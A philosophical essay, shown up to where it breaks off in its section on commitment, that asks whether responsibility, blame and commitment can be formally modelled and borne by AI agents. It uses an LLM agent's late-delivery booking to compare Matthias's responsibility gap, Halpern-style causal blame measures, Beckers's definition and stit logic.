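# Can responsibility, commitment and assumed risk be formalised, and can artificial systems bear them?

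## What is being asked, and the terms needed to ask it

Responsibility, commitment and assumed risk are features of agency, the capacity to act. People answer for what they do, make binding promises and stake money on uncertain outcomes. Philosophers and lawyers have long studied what these practices require of a person, and logicians and computer scientists have tried to define these requirements exactly. AI systems now buy, book and negotiate for their owners, which raises the question of whether a machine could meet the same requirements.

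### A late delivery

Suppose a machine parts retailer runs an LLM agent, meaning a large language model that has tools and a goal and acts over several steps. The agent promises a customer a spare part by Friday and offers her 1,000 dollars if it is late. It then has to choose between two couriers. One is late 2% of the time, and the other is late 10% of the time but costs 50 dollars less. The agent books the cheaper courier, and the part is late.

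Even on money alone the booking was poor, since eight extra percentage points of lateness cost the retailer 80 dollars on average and saved it 50. (The word "promises" describes how the customer reads the message. Whether the agent itself promised anything is part of the dispute.)

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* applies his division to computers. Causal responsibility is only a relation between a cause and its consequences. The courier's van, the agent's booking and the retailer's decision to install the agent all have it, and a snowstorm could too. Role responsibility covers the duties of a position, such as a shipping manager's duty to watch over deliveries. Capacity responsibility is the ability to understand what a norm requires, reason about it and control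 one's conduct accordingly.

*Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) sets out the philosopher David Shoemaker's division of moral responsibility into attributability, answerability and accountability. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses their own attitudes or values. If the shipping manager set up the agent to cut every bill and let customers wait, the late part expresses her priorities. She is answerable if the customer may rightly ask her to explain or justify what happened, and accountable if the customer may rightly blame her or demand sanctions or repair. Another philosopher, Angela Smith, holds that answerability covers all three. On either view, the customer can want an explanation without wanting anyone punished.

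An explanation in this sense is more than a record of causes. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, contrasts an eyewitness, who gives a detached report, with a person who answers for her conduct by giving the reasons she thought justified it. A log file that included the two couriers' prices would be like the eyewitness's report, however complete it was.

Legal liability concerns who must pay or face punishment under the law. It usually requires fault, which Joel Feinberg analysed into three conditions: the act caused the harm, the act made harm inappropriately likely through intention or negligence, and the harm was of the sort the act made likely. The booking looks faulty by this test if the better courier would have arrived on time, but it is less clear whose fault it was. Helen Nissenbaum observed that with software, the designer tends to meet the fault condition while the user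 meets the causal one. Strict liability does not require fault, and neither does the retailer's own offer. If the offer is binding, the 1,000 dollars are due whatever made the part late, even if the question of blame is unresolved.

Three more distinctions matter for commitment, risk and judgement. The first is between an intention and a commitment to someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, many philosophers of action, including Michael Bratman, hold that intentions have their own role in long-term planning and are more than combinations of desire and belief. The retailer's agent might store a plan to ship on Wednesday, then replace it with a better one without wronging anyone. But once the customer has been promised Wednesday, she has a claim to shipment that day. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, calls such obligations directed, meaning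 that the promiser owes them to a particular person, who can complain on her own behalf as a stranger cannot. A commitment of this kind is a normative status, which means that it holds whether or not anyone acts on it. The computer scientists Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores denied that a computer can make commitments at all.

Being exposed to a loss also differs from knowingly accepting it, and a party assumes a risk only if it does both. The customer may lose a day's work, but nobody told her the odds. The retailer may lose 1,000 dollars, but it may not have accepted that risk. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, holds that an operator who puts a machine into service as its manufacturer specified thereby signals that she accepts responsibility for the results. That fits a retailer that authorised late-delivery offers. If the agent came up with the 1,000 dollars unprompted, however,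 the retailer faces a loss that it never knowingly accepted. The agent can process both probabilities but has no money to lose.

Finally, to be open to assessment is to be continually subject to other people's judgement and able to be moved by it. This takes more than being evaluated from outside, as when the retailer scores the agent's bookings or an engineer tests a thermometer. When the customer resents a careless manager (resentment is one of what philosophers call the reactive attitudes), the manager can see the point of her complaint. Engineers can change a model's behaviour by retraining it on bad scores, but that doesn't settle whether the judgement moved the model or the engineers did.

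### Two questions and three standards of success

One question is whether a formal or third-person model can capture responsibility, commitment and assumed risk. A third-person model describes an agent from outside, as an object to explain or predict. The other question is whether an artificial system can be a bearer of these features, meaning the party to which a responsibility, commitment or loss belongs.

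Formalising responsibility, commitment and assumed risk would not settle whether artificial systems can bear them. The retailer's offer reduces to a rule that moves 1,000 dollars from the retailer's account to the customer's if the part arrives after Friday. Software can execute that rule perfectly, but the retailer still owes the money. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, study procedures by which several agents reach a decision together. They define a procedure's gap as the set of outcomes for which no agent is individually responsible, and prove that, when every agent has perfect information, the gap is empty if and only if the procedure is what they call an elected dictatorship. The proof does not depend on whether the agents are people, companies or scripts, so it also leaves open whether a script can be responsible for anything.

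Conversely, a machine could have one of these features before anyone has formalised it. Matthias points out that neural networks learn distinctions for which their trainers cannot supply an algorithm, such as how to recognise a distorted printed character. If a later machine learned to be sensitive to what it owes people in the same way, it would have the feature, or a good part of it, without anyone having a definition, just as people kept promises before anyone had a theory of promising. The machine's numerical weights are formal, but they would not supply the missing definition. A complete list of them would reproduce the machine's behaviour without stating what makes a promise binding, and a complete map of a person's neurons would not state it either.

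The standard for success depends on the aim. The least demanding aim is to match the verdicts that careful people or courts would reach. The rule "whoever's name is on the invoice is responsible" might do this in most delivery disputes, but it would not explain any of the verdicts. Explaining a verdict means finding the features that make it correct, which also allows the model to handle cases unlike those its author had in mind. A third aim is to make something a bearer of responsibility, commitment or risk, which no definition can do alone. A legislature could perhaps make a software agent liable by attaching a fund to it, but no statute could make the late delivery of a part express the agent's values.

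Philosophers disagree about how far matching falls short of explaining. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the disagreement about AI to an older one about whether being responsible or holding someone responsible comes first. On one view, which they credit to Peter Strawson, our reactive attitudes constitute responsibility, so a model that tracked those attitudes accurately would capture a great deal of what responsibility is. On the rival view, facts about control and knowledge determine whether someone is responsible, and the attitudes are at best good evidence. Defenders of the rival view can easily explain why a society that started blaming small children would be mistaken, since the children lack the relevant capacities. Defenders of the first view have to add that a response must be fitting as well as common, and a model that only predicts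 how people respond does not provide a standard for which responses are fitting.

There is a similar disagreement about minds. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett hold that it is appropriate to ascribe beliefs and goals to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour well, while realists also require the right internal states. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) takes the practical view and treats the pressing question as whether it is useful to interact with an AI as if it had goals. Answering that question may be enough to design a workable market, but it does not settle whether the agent in the courier case is answerable to the customer.

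### The responsibility gap

The best-known argument about machines and responsibility is the one that Matthias published in 2004. He wrote about learning machines, and he mostly treated moral and legal responsibility together. His reasoning comes to this:

1. A person is justly responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, which requires that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among alternatives in the light of them.
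2. With an ordinary machine someone has that control: the operator while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer when it does not.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in surroundings that neither party can predict or control, and it is often too fast or too well informed for a human to supervise.
4. So, for a growing class of machine actions, no person has enough control.
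5. So no person is justly responsible for those actions.
6. Yet someone ought to be responsible for them.

Premise 6 is mostly implicit in Matthias, but much of the argument depends on it. In one of his examples, an adaptive elevator strands an executive for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and a large sum is lost. Matthias also describes a remotely driven Mars vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm. He says nobody is responsible for that accident and society absorbs the cost. Someone who accepts the first five premises can say the same of the elevator. Da Silva similarly says that natural disasters leave no responsibility gap, because we have no robust intuition that anybody should be morally responsible for them.

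Matthias defined the responsibility gap as a case where no human is responsible, and set aside whether the machine is intelligent. Later definitions, such as Oimann and Tollon's, add that the machine is not responsible either. This condition is needed because a machine that could bear the responsibility would fill the gap. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) presents the gap as what follows if autonomous systems are denied moral agency. A responsibility gap, then, is a harm for which it seems that someone should be responsible, though neither the machine nor any person meets the conditions for responsibility.

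The word "seems" matters because a gap defined without it may be impossible. In *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) define a gap as a case in which an artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting, but no human being can be blamed for it. They then argue that such cases cannot exist. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to attribute it, and if there is a reason to do something, it must be possible to do it. Fitting blame can therefore always be attributed to someone, which contradicts the second half of the definition. The argument is valid on their definition, given that they tie "fitting" to having a reason. It does not apply to Da Silva's version, which defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that robust intuitions demand and the amount that leading theories can assign. On that version, however, some gaps may turn out to be errors in the intuitions.

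Those who deny the gap reject different steps in the argument. Some reply that somebody did have enough control earlier. We blame a drunk driver, who cannot steer properly, for getting into the car. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks extend this indirect blame to the designers, manufacturers and regulators who make a machine's actions possible. In the courier case, it could fall on a manager who told the agent to minimise shipping costs and never mentioned the penalty. Matthias partly concedes the point in a note, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without proper warnings, but he calls this a separate issue. He also dismisses statistical knowledge because a 97% success rate does not rule out error. He seems to dismiss it too quickly, since the 10% figure is enough to criticise the booking even though nobody could have predicted that this particular parcel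 would be late.

How much control premise 4 requires matters for the same reason. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates the argument for AI agents and notes that users, developers and deployers lack complete control over them, but employers also lack complete control over their staff. Matthias's phrase is "enough control", and the retailer may well have had enough, since it could have capped the agent's offers or fixed the courier.

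A second reply is to accept that no person is responsible but deny premise 6, on the grounds that some harms are accidents. Opponents of this reply often imagine a human in the machine's place. They argue that we would blame a clerk who had booked that courier, so blame must be due when a machine books it. Johannes Himmelreich includes this comparison in his definition of a gap. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that an agent without moral competence is better compared with a young child, whom nobody blames.

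Kiener takes a third route and revises premise 1. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had a prior obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault. His example is a careful lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck and still owes the parents an answer. If this account is applied to AI, many people are answerable for the same harm, so the problem is an abundance of answerable people rather than a gap. Shoemaker denies that the blameless driver is answerable. Even if Kiener is right, the driver can avert blame by showing that he took due care, so a customer who wants someone to blame may get only an explanation. Da Silva makes the general point that filling a gap in one form of responsibility can leave a gap in another.

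Two papers from 2025 challenge the concept of a responsibility gap itself. Veluwenkamp (2025), in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, calls it defective and divides it into epistemic gaps, where it is hard to identify who is to blame, and misalignments of control. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the AI version reduces either to the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute that none stands out, or to questions about collective agency. The wording of the definition matters because, under Naumov and Tao's, a gap exists whenever no single agent is individually responsible for an outcome, even if no machine is involved. A standard example is a three-member committee that imposes a pay cut after a majority supports each of three conditions for it, although every member rejected at least one condition and so opposed the cut.

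If the retailer pays and the manager was careless, the courier case has no gap in liability and probably none in accountability. Löhr thinks something is still missing, because the customer received a promise, promises create obligations to particular people, and she would naturally direct her complaint at the chatbot that produced the words. He argues that treating the chatbot as a proxy for its owner does not solve this. Either we broaden the notion of responsibility to cover the machine, as he prefers, or we conclude that the machine never really spoke.

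## Formal definitions of responsibility and blame

Most formal definitions of responsibility start with who caused the harm, as disputes about responsibility usually do. The obvious test for a cause is whether the harm would have happened without it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) describes a simple case in which this test fails. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy was ready to throw his own rock if she didn't, so the bottle would have shattered anyway, and by this test Suzy did not cause the damage.

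### Causal models

Causal models can handle cases like this. A causal model is a set of variables with equations that fix how each variable depends on the others. Suzy's case needs three variables, for whether Suzy throws, whether Billy throws, and whether the bottle shatters. Each has the value 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Whether Suzy throws depends on something outside the model. Billy throws exactly when Suzy does not, and the bottle shatters if at least one of them throws.

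The equations also cover situations that never arose. To work out what would have happened if Billy had stood still, we replace his equation with the value 0, leave the other equations alone and recalculate. This replacement is an intervention. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl used interventions to define an actual cause, meaning an event that brought about a particular outcome on a particular occasion. In the version that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use, an actual cause has to meet three conditions:

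1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. Had the event gone differently, the outcome would not have happened, provided that we hold some of the other variables at the values they actually had. We can choose which ones to hold, and we can also choose none.
3. The event has no superfluous parts.

Suzy's throw passes because, if we hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw, the bottle stays whole without Suzy's rock. The third condition excludes causes such as "dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing", since the sneeze did nothing to start the fire.

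### Degrees of responsibility and blame

On this definition an event either is a cause or is not, which loses some distinctions that people care about. Suppose that Mr. B wins an election by 11 votes to 0. Each supporter seems less responsible for his victory than if he had won by 6 to 5. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn this thought into a number. They use an earlier version of the definition, which also lets us imagine that other variables had values they did not actually have. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

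1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. An act that is not a cause has degree 0.

At 6 to 5, every vote for Mr. B is already decisive, so k is 0 and each of his six supporters has degree 1. At 11 to 0, five other voters have to switch sides before one more switch would defeat him, so k is 5 and each voter has degree 1/6. At 1001 to 0, the degree falls to 1/501. The degrees add up to 6 in the close election and to just under 2 in the unanimous ones, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

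The result can depend on how much detail the model includes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. In a model that records only who threw, both are causes, each with degree of responsibility 1/2. If we add variables for whose rock hit the bottle, Billy is no longer a cause. Suzy's degree then rises to 1 if we allow the possibility that Billy's accurate throw misses, and stays at 1/2 if we rule that out as unreasonable. Chockler and Halpern accept both treatments and leave the choice to the modeller.

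Some evidence suggests that the Chockler–Halpern measure matches ordinary judgement. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups of people played a game of counting triangles. The measure predicted how participants assigned responsibility within a group better than either the simple counterfactual test or a measure based on how far each player's count was from the right answer. However, a game with known rules and a visible score is a favourable setting because everyone agrees on the causal model.

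Responsibility in this sense ignores what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations that the agent thought possible before acting, weighted by how probable she thought each one. Suppose that Suzy considers four situations equally likely:

- The bottle is already broken, so her throw would have degree 0.
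- Her rock and Billy's will hit together, which gives her 1/2.
- Her rock will hit first, which gives her 1 (if we may imagine Billy missing).
- Billy will not throw at all, which also gives her 1.

Her degree of blame is the average, 5/8.

Responsibility and blame can differ completely. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the other nine have 0, but each of the ten has blame 1/10. If the marksman with the live bullet had been wrongly certain that he had a blank, his blame would be 0.

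That last result seems too lenient if he had been careless in checking. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor whose patient dies because a drug is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. If the doctor had never heard of the danger, his blame is 0 relative to what he believed. His blame is high relative to what he would have believed if he had read the literature and taken the patient's blood pressure. We could also use his beliefs after the death. According to Hart and Tony Honoré, different legal theories have favoured each of these three sets of beliefs. The mathematics works equally well with any of them, and Chockler and Halpern say it is the lawyer's job to persuade the court to adopt a particular one.

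Their measure deliberately leaves out intentions and alternatives. For example, they consider Truman partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether his act was morally reprehensible depends on what else he could have done and what would have followed.

### The cost of doing better

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the action the agent took with each action it could have taken. The first component of their definition is the difference in risk, δ, which is the probability of the bad outcome given the actual action minus its probability given the alternative. If the alternative was riskier, δ is 0.

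The second ingredient is cost. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, his inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we don't usually blame him for it. So they reduce δ when the alternative would have cost more:

degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N.

If the alternative had no higher cost, the extra cost is 0 and blameworthiness equals δ. When there are several alternatives, blameworthiness is the highest figure that any of them gives. The modeller chooses N to reflect how much cost should excuse, and the larger N is, the less cost matters. *Learning Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility and Blame* (2018) explains that N has to be larger than the cost of any available action, since blame should not be negative.

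In the courier case, the retailer's agent chose a courier with a 10% risk of lateness over one with a 2% risk, so δ is 0.08. The safer courier would have cost 50 dollars more. If we treat a dollar as one unit of cost and set the cheaper courier's cost to zero, the degree of blameworthiness is 0.08 × (N − 50)/N.

| N | Share of δ that remains | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 17% | 0.013 |
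| 100 | 50% | 0.040 |
| 500 | 90% | 0.072 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 0.076 |
| 10,000 | 99.5% | 0.080 |

So the blame for the same booking can range from almost zero to nearly the full 0.08, depending on N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the right amount of mitigation "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary with the situation. The blame also depends on where we start counting costs. If we count the couriers' full prices, say 100 and 150 dollars, N has to exceed 150 and the blame cannot fall below 0.053.

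The figure also depends on which alternatives the agent had. Suppose the agent could have sent the part by taxi for 400 dollars more than the cheap courier, with no risk of lateness. Then δ relative to the taxi is 0.10. With N at 1,000, the taxi comparison gives only 0.060, so the figure stays at 0.076, from the comparison with the safer courier. With N at 10,000, the taxi comparison gives 0.096, which becomes the figure.

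The two-courier figure never exceeds 0.08, however large N is, and it would be the same if the part were for a hospital ventilator. The formula measures how much the agent's choice added to the risk of an outcome. It accounts for how bad that outcome is only if the modeller chooses a larger N when more is at stake. It also leaves out the 1,000 dollars that the retailer promised.

The formula also gives the same result whether or not the part was actually late. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner intend this, because they assess blameworthiness by looking forward from the moment of choice, and causation by looking back at what happened. They cite the psychologist Fiery Cushman, who found that people judge how wrong an act was largely by the agent's state of mind, but also consider what the act caused when they judge punishment.

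Their third component of moral responsibility is intention. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome by an action if it would have had no reason to prefer that action had the outcome been the same whatever it did. If the retailer's agent would have saved the 50 dollars whichever courier it used, it would have booked the safer one. So it intended the saving but not the delay, which seems right.

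However, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition counts an action as intended only if its expected utility was at least as high as that of every alternative. Including the penalty, the cheap booking was worse for the retailer by 30 dollars on average. If the agent's utility function is the retailer's profit, the definition oddly implies that the agent did not book the cheap courier intentionally. We can avoid this by giving the agent a utility function that ignores the penalty, but then we have inferred what it wanted from what it did. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge the general problem that agents do not "have" complete probabilities and utilities.

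Intention also depends on which variables the model includes. In one version of the trolley problem, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it kills five others. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the man and for his death, the agent intended the trolley to hit him but did not intend his death. If a single variable covers both, she intended his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not say how to combine causation, blameworthiness and intention into one verdict, because they think the answer isn't clear.

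### Beckers's two conditions

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, wants a definition that people can apply to AI systems and that the systems can use when choosing what to do. He begins with a schema in which an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed that it could have avoided being responsible by doing something else.

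He treats the control condition as met for present AI systems, proposing that any action that results from the correct operation of the program is under the system's control. The remaining conditions are a causal one and an epistemic one, which concerns the agent's beliefs. The epistemic condition is circular as it stands because it uses the word "responsible", so anyone who adopts the schema has to replace it with something they can calculate.

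Beckers compares his replacement with two other definitions. The first, which he regards as the most influential formalisation, comes from a 2012 paper by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees. They define a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set. In the 11–0 election, any six votes are enough for victory but five are not, so every vote is a cause. Their epistemic condition is that the agent failed to minimise the probability of *causing* the outcome. The second is a yes-or-no definition that Beckers builds from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's work. It requires instead that the agent failed to minimise the probability of the outcome itself, whoever might cause it.

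These two conditions usually agree, but Beckers describes a case in which they differ. Two snipers shoot, and their bullets pierce the victim's heart at the same moment. If each sniper was certain that the other would shoot, neither believed that holding fire would make the death any less likely. Nobody is then responsible for the death under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition, which Beckers considers unacceptable. Braham and van Hees's condition makes both snipers responsible, since each could have made sure that he was not a cause.

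Another case keeps Beckers from fully siding with Braham and van Hees. A bomb has two switches, and either one will set it off. A man turns on the first switch, thinking that his colleague will probably turn on the second. She leaves hers off, and the bomb explodes. The man is surely responsible, because he made the explosion certain. But the bomb also has a detonator that works only when his switch is off and hers is on, so leaving his switch off would have counted as a cause too if she had turned hers on, as he expected. Turning his switch on was therefore the choice that made him least likely to be a cause, so he is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition.

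His own condition gives priority to the outcome. An agent is responsible if it believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. It is also responsible if some alternative would have made the agent less likely to cause the outcome without making the outcome more likely. The man with the switch is responsible under the first clause, and the snipers are responsible under the second.

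Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner could stand by their verdict on the snipers. They think it reasonable that a man who votes for a candidate whom the army would have installed anyway has a blameworthiness of 0 for the result, if the army was certain to succeed. They add that nobody can be certain of this, but near-certainty changes little. If each sniper was 99% sure that the other would shoot, each has a blameworthiness of only 0.01, ignoring costs, whereas Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame for each is about 0.5. The excuse that the result would have happened anyway is plausible for the voter but much less so for a man who has just shot somebody, so the snipers are a serious problem for any definition based only on how much an act changed the probability of harm.

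Beckers also disagrees with both earlier approaches about causation. Braham and van Hees's framework links people's strategies directly to the outcome, without intermediate steps, so it cannot represent a slower sniper whose bullet misses because the victim has already fallen. Against the Halpern–Pearl definition, Beckers describes a man who loads a second man's gun. The second man does not shoot, and a third, who shoots only if the second does not, kills the prisoner. The definition makes the loading part of a cause of the death, although the loaded gun never fired. Beckers keeps the idea of a necessary element of a sufficient set but applies it along chains of intermediate events. He also requires that an alternative action was available that would not have produced the outcome by the same path or part of it.

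Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility, which is a weighted sum of how much the action raised the probability of the outcome and how much it raised the probability of causing it. Suppose one sniper always shoots and his partner almost never does, and each knows this about the other. When both shoot, the reliable sniper is more responsible, since he had reason to think the death depended on him. Beckers points out that his measure fits experiments by Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado. People assigned more responsibility to the agent who acted typically when either of two acts was enough for an outcome, and to the agent who acted untypically when both acts were necessary.

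Beckers treats responsibility as a precondition for blame, but blame also depends on whether the outcome was good or bad and on what the agent would have had to give up to avoid it. He sets aside responsibility that doesn't come from causation, such as a captain's responsibility for whatever happens on the ship.

### Seeing to it that something happens

The definitions so far all rest on causal models or games. Stit logic (short for "seeing to it that") instead describes agency through the futures that a choice leaves open. It represents time as a tree, with a single past and a future that can branch in many ways from any moment. A complete path through the tree is a history. At each moment, an agent's available actions divide the histories through that moment into groups, and acting confines the future to one of these groups. An agent sees to it that something happens if it happens in every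 history in the chosen group. The logic also assumes that agents are independent, so that whatever one agent chooses at a moment is compatible with any choice the others make at that moment.

By this standard, the retailer's agent did not see to it that the part was late, because booking the cheap courier left open histories in which the part arrived on time, and these were more likely than the ones in which it was late. The agent could not have seen to it that the part was on time either, because even the safer courier is sometimes late.

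In *A Stit Logic of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2022) add operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. An agent knows something if it holds in every situation the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. They model an agent's intentions at a moment as sets of situations it aims at, and require these sets to be compatible with one another. They use these operators to define three categories of responsibility, each of which can take the form of a contribution or an omission.

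| Category | Contribution | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The agent saw to it that the outcome happened | The outcome happened and the agent did not see to it that it wouldn't |
| Informational | The agent knew that it was seeing to it | The outcome happened and the agent knew that it was not preventing it |
| Motivational | The agent intended to see to it | The outcome happened and the agent intended not to prevent it |

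Ramírez Abarca (2023), in *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility*, illustrates why a court might want such a scheme. A driver in Texas has killed a traffic officer who was holding a stop sign at a school crossing, and is charged with first-degree murder. The fact that her car killed him establishes only causal responsibility. She is informationally responsible only if she knew what she was doing, and motivationally responsible only if she meant to do it. The judge must distinguish these kinds of responsibility because the driver faces the death penalty.

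Obligations determine whether responsibility brings blame or praise. Each history has a numerical value, and an agent ought to bring something about if all the best available actions would do so. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen distinguish three senses of "ought". One is objective, one depends on what the agent can tell apart, and one depends on which action has the highest expected value given the agent's beliefs. When something an agent ought to have brought about does not happen, the agent's blame is lowest if it neither knew of nor intended its failure, and highest if it both knew of and intended it. An agent that knew of its failure without intending it is blamed more than one that intended it without knowing.

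In the courier case, booking the safer courier had the higher expected value, so the agent ought to have booked it. If the agent knew it was not doing so, it is to blame for the booking to at least a middling degree. But it had no obligation to see to it that the part arrived on time, since none of its options guaranteed this. The logic therefore assigns blame for the choice of courier but not for the delay, whereas Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gives a small degree of blameworthiness for the delay.

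The omission column is very broad. The customer also did not see to it that the part would be on time, so she too is causally responsible for the delay by omission. Ramírez Abarca's later description of omissions requires that the agent could, to some extent, have prevented the outcome, which would exclude the customer. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner object to an earlier stit account of responsibility because its logic has no counterfactuals, so they expect it to have difficulty with some standard puzzles about causation.

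### When no member of a group is responsible

A hypothetical board of eleven votes unanimously to keep selling a faulty machine part, although a simple majority would have been enough. Before the vote, each member thought that every other member had a 90% chance of voting yes, independently of the rest. How responsible is each member for the sales?

| Definition | Each member | The board as a single agent |
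|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility | 1/6 | 1 |
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's blameworthiness, ignoring cost | 0.0015 | 1 |
| Beckers's definition | Responsible | Responsible |
| Stit logic, causal contribution | Not responsible | Responsible |

The figure of 0.0015 is so low because one vote makes a difference only if the other ten split evenly, which each member thought very unlikely. All eleven figures add up to less than 0.02. In stit logic, no single yes vote guarantees that the motion passes, so no member saw to it that the motion passed, although the board did. Philosophers use the term "responsibility void" for a case in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is.

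Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same thing with fishermen who together exhaust their fish stocks. Each fisherman correctly expects the others to overfish, so each has a low degree of blameworthiness. They call it "somewhat disconcerting" that this degree can fall well below an equal share. If the fishermen are treated as one agent, the group's degree of blameworthiness is close to 1, because they could have agreed to limit their catch. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measure might help divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the details to future research.

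Beckers's definition leaves no responsibility void in the boardroom example. Each member could have voted no, which would have removed any chance of their vote causing the sales and would not have made the sales more likely. This verdict seems better, since otherwise board members could escape individual responsibility just by being reliably unanimous. Whether a void exists therefore depends partly on the definition, and a looser one than Naumov and Tao's could assign individual responsibility for some outcomes where theirs assigns none.

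Voids matter in practice for AI because developers can have several LLM agents vote on an action or check each other's work. Recent formal work covers decision procedures in general. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) examines decisions that agents take in sequence, and *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) examines agents who oversee one another. Both draw on stit logic and the philosophical literature on voids. Such general definitions apply as readily to a panel of LLM agents as to a board of directors, provided that someone can specify the agents' options and, where the definition requires it, their beliefs.

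*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares language models' judgements of responsibility and blame with three psychological theories of how people make such judgements, by Bernard Weiner, Kelly Shaver, and Bertram Malle and colleagues. The study uses separate tasks for responsibility and blame, since an excuse can reduce blame while responsibility remains. It labels the intermediate steps of a judgement as well as the final verdict. The study is relevant to Beckers's hope that AI systems could use a definition of responsibility in their own decisions. A model that judged such cases well would have part of the skill this requires, without necessarily being responsible for anything itself.

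### What the definitions take as given

All of these definitions require someone to decide which outcomes are bad. Chockler and Halpern's measure works the same way for a victory as for a death, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say they have "implicitly been thinking" of a bad outcome. When they apply their formula to a good outcome, Bob gets the maximum score for Tom's survival merely because he didn't shoot him. They therefore define praiseworthiness separately, by comparison with a default action such as doing nothing. In stit logic, the modeller enters the values of the histories directly.

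Where the agent's beliefs matter, they are also an input. For the courier booking, we could use the late rates in the agent's records, any probabilities it stated when asked, or those a competent shipping clerk would have used. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would replace a drunk driver's own estimate of the danger with a better one, but their formula does not determine which estimate is better. They expect "far from complete agreement" about what a reasonable person's probabilities and utilities would be.

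Finally, the modeller decides who counts as an agent. The formula 1/(k + 1) is not restricted to agents, and Chockler and Halpern propose using it to check computer programs and to design fault-tolerant systems. A component with degree of responsibility 1 for a system's working is a single point of failure. An engineer who finds one will add a backup, but will not consider the component answerable for anything. Beckers requires only "a minimal notion of agency" and assumes that a working AI system controls its actions.

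The modellers can reply that this is a reasonable division of labour. Probability theory is useful even though it does not specify how likely rain is. Formal definitions of responsibility likewise show what follows from a given set of assumptions, and they help people find where they disagree. Two people who argue about the courier booking may discover that they accept the same probabilities and differ only about N. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner similarly argue that English has a few words, such as "blame" and "culpability", for many related ideas, and that causal models make it easier to separate them.

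This reply works well for bad outcomes and for beliefs, because legislatures already decide which harms matter and courts regularly decide what a doctor or a driver should have known. It helps less with deciding who counts as an agent, at least for anyone who wants to know whether a machine can be responsible. With N at 1,000, the courier booking has a blameworthiness of 0.076 if an LLM agent made it. If we use the probabilities a competent clerk would have used, the figure is also 0.076 for a human clerk and for a ten-line script that always picks the lowest price.

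## Formal models of commitment

None of the blame formulas includes the fact that somebody promised the customer her part by Friday. Researchers have formalised such commitments in three main ways: as persistence in a plan, as a relation in which one party owes something to another, and as a move in a game by which a party changes its own later choices.

A very simple program is a useful test case for all of them. Suppose the retailer backs its offer by depositing 1,000 dollars with an escrow program, which holds money until a condition determines who gets it. The program only reads the courier's tracking feed at midnight on Friday, then returns the money to the retailer if the feed shows a delivery or pays it to the customer if not.

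### Sticking to a plan

Bratman's account of intention starts from the fact that people have limited time to think. A shipping manager who has decided to send a part on Wednesday stops comparing Wednesday with Tuesday. She works out how to send it and turns down a Wednesday meeting that would get in the way. Bratman treated intentions as partial plans to which the agent is committed.

*Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned this account into a logic that could also serve as a specification for artificial agents. A 1994 summary of the theory, *Cohen and Levesque*, lists seven properties of intention that Cohen and Levesque took from Bratman. For example, agents tend to try again when they fail, avoid new intentions that conflict with old ones, and need not intend every side effect they expect.

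Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that p if:

1. It believes that p is not true now, and has the goal that p will eventually be true.
2. It will not drop this goal until it believes either that p has come true or that p never will.

An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of believing that it is about to perform the action and then performing it. Requiring this belief rules out performing the action by accident. In a weaker version, the agent may also drop the goal when another specified condition holds, such as a customer cancelling an order.

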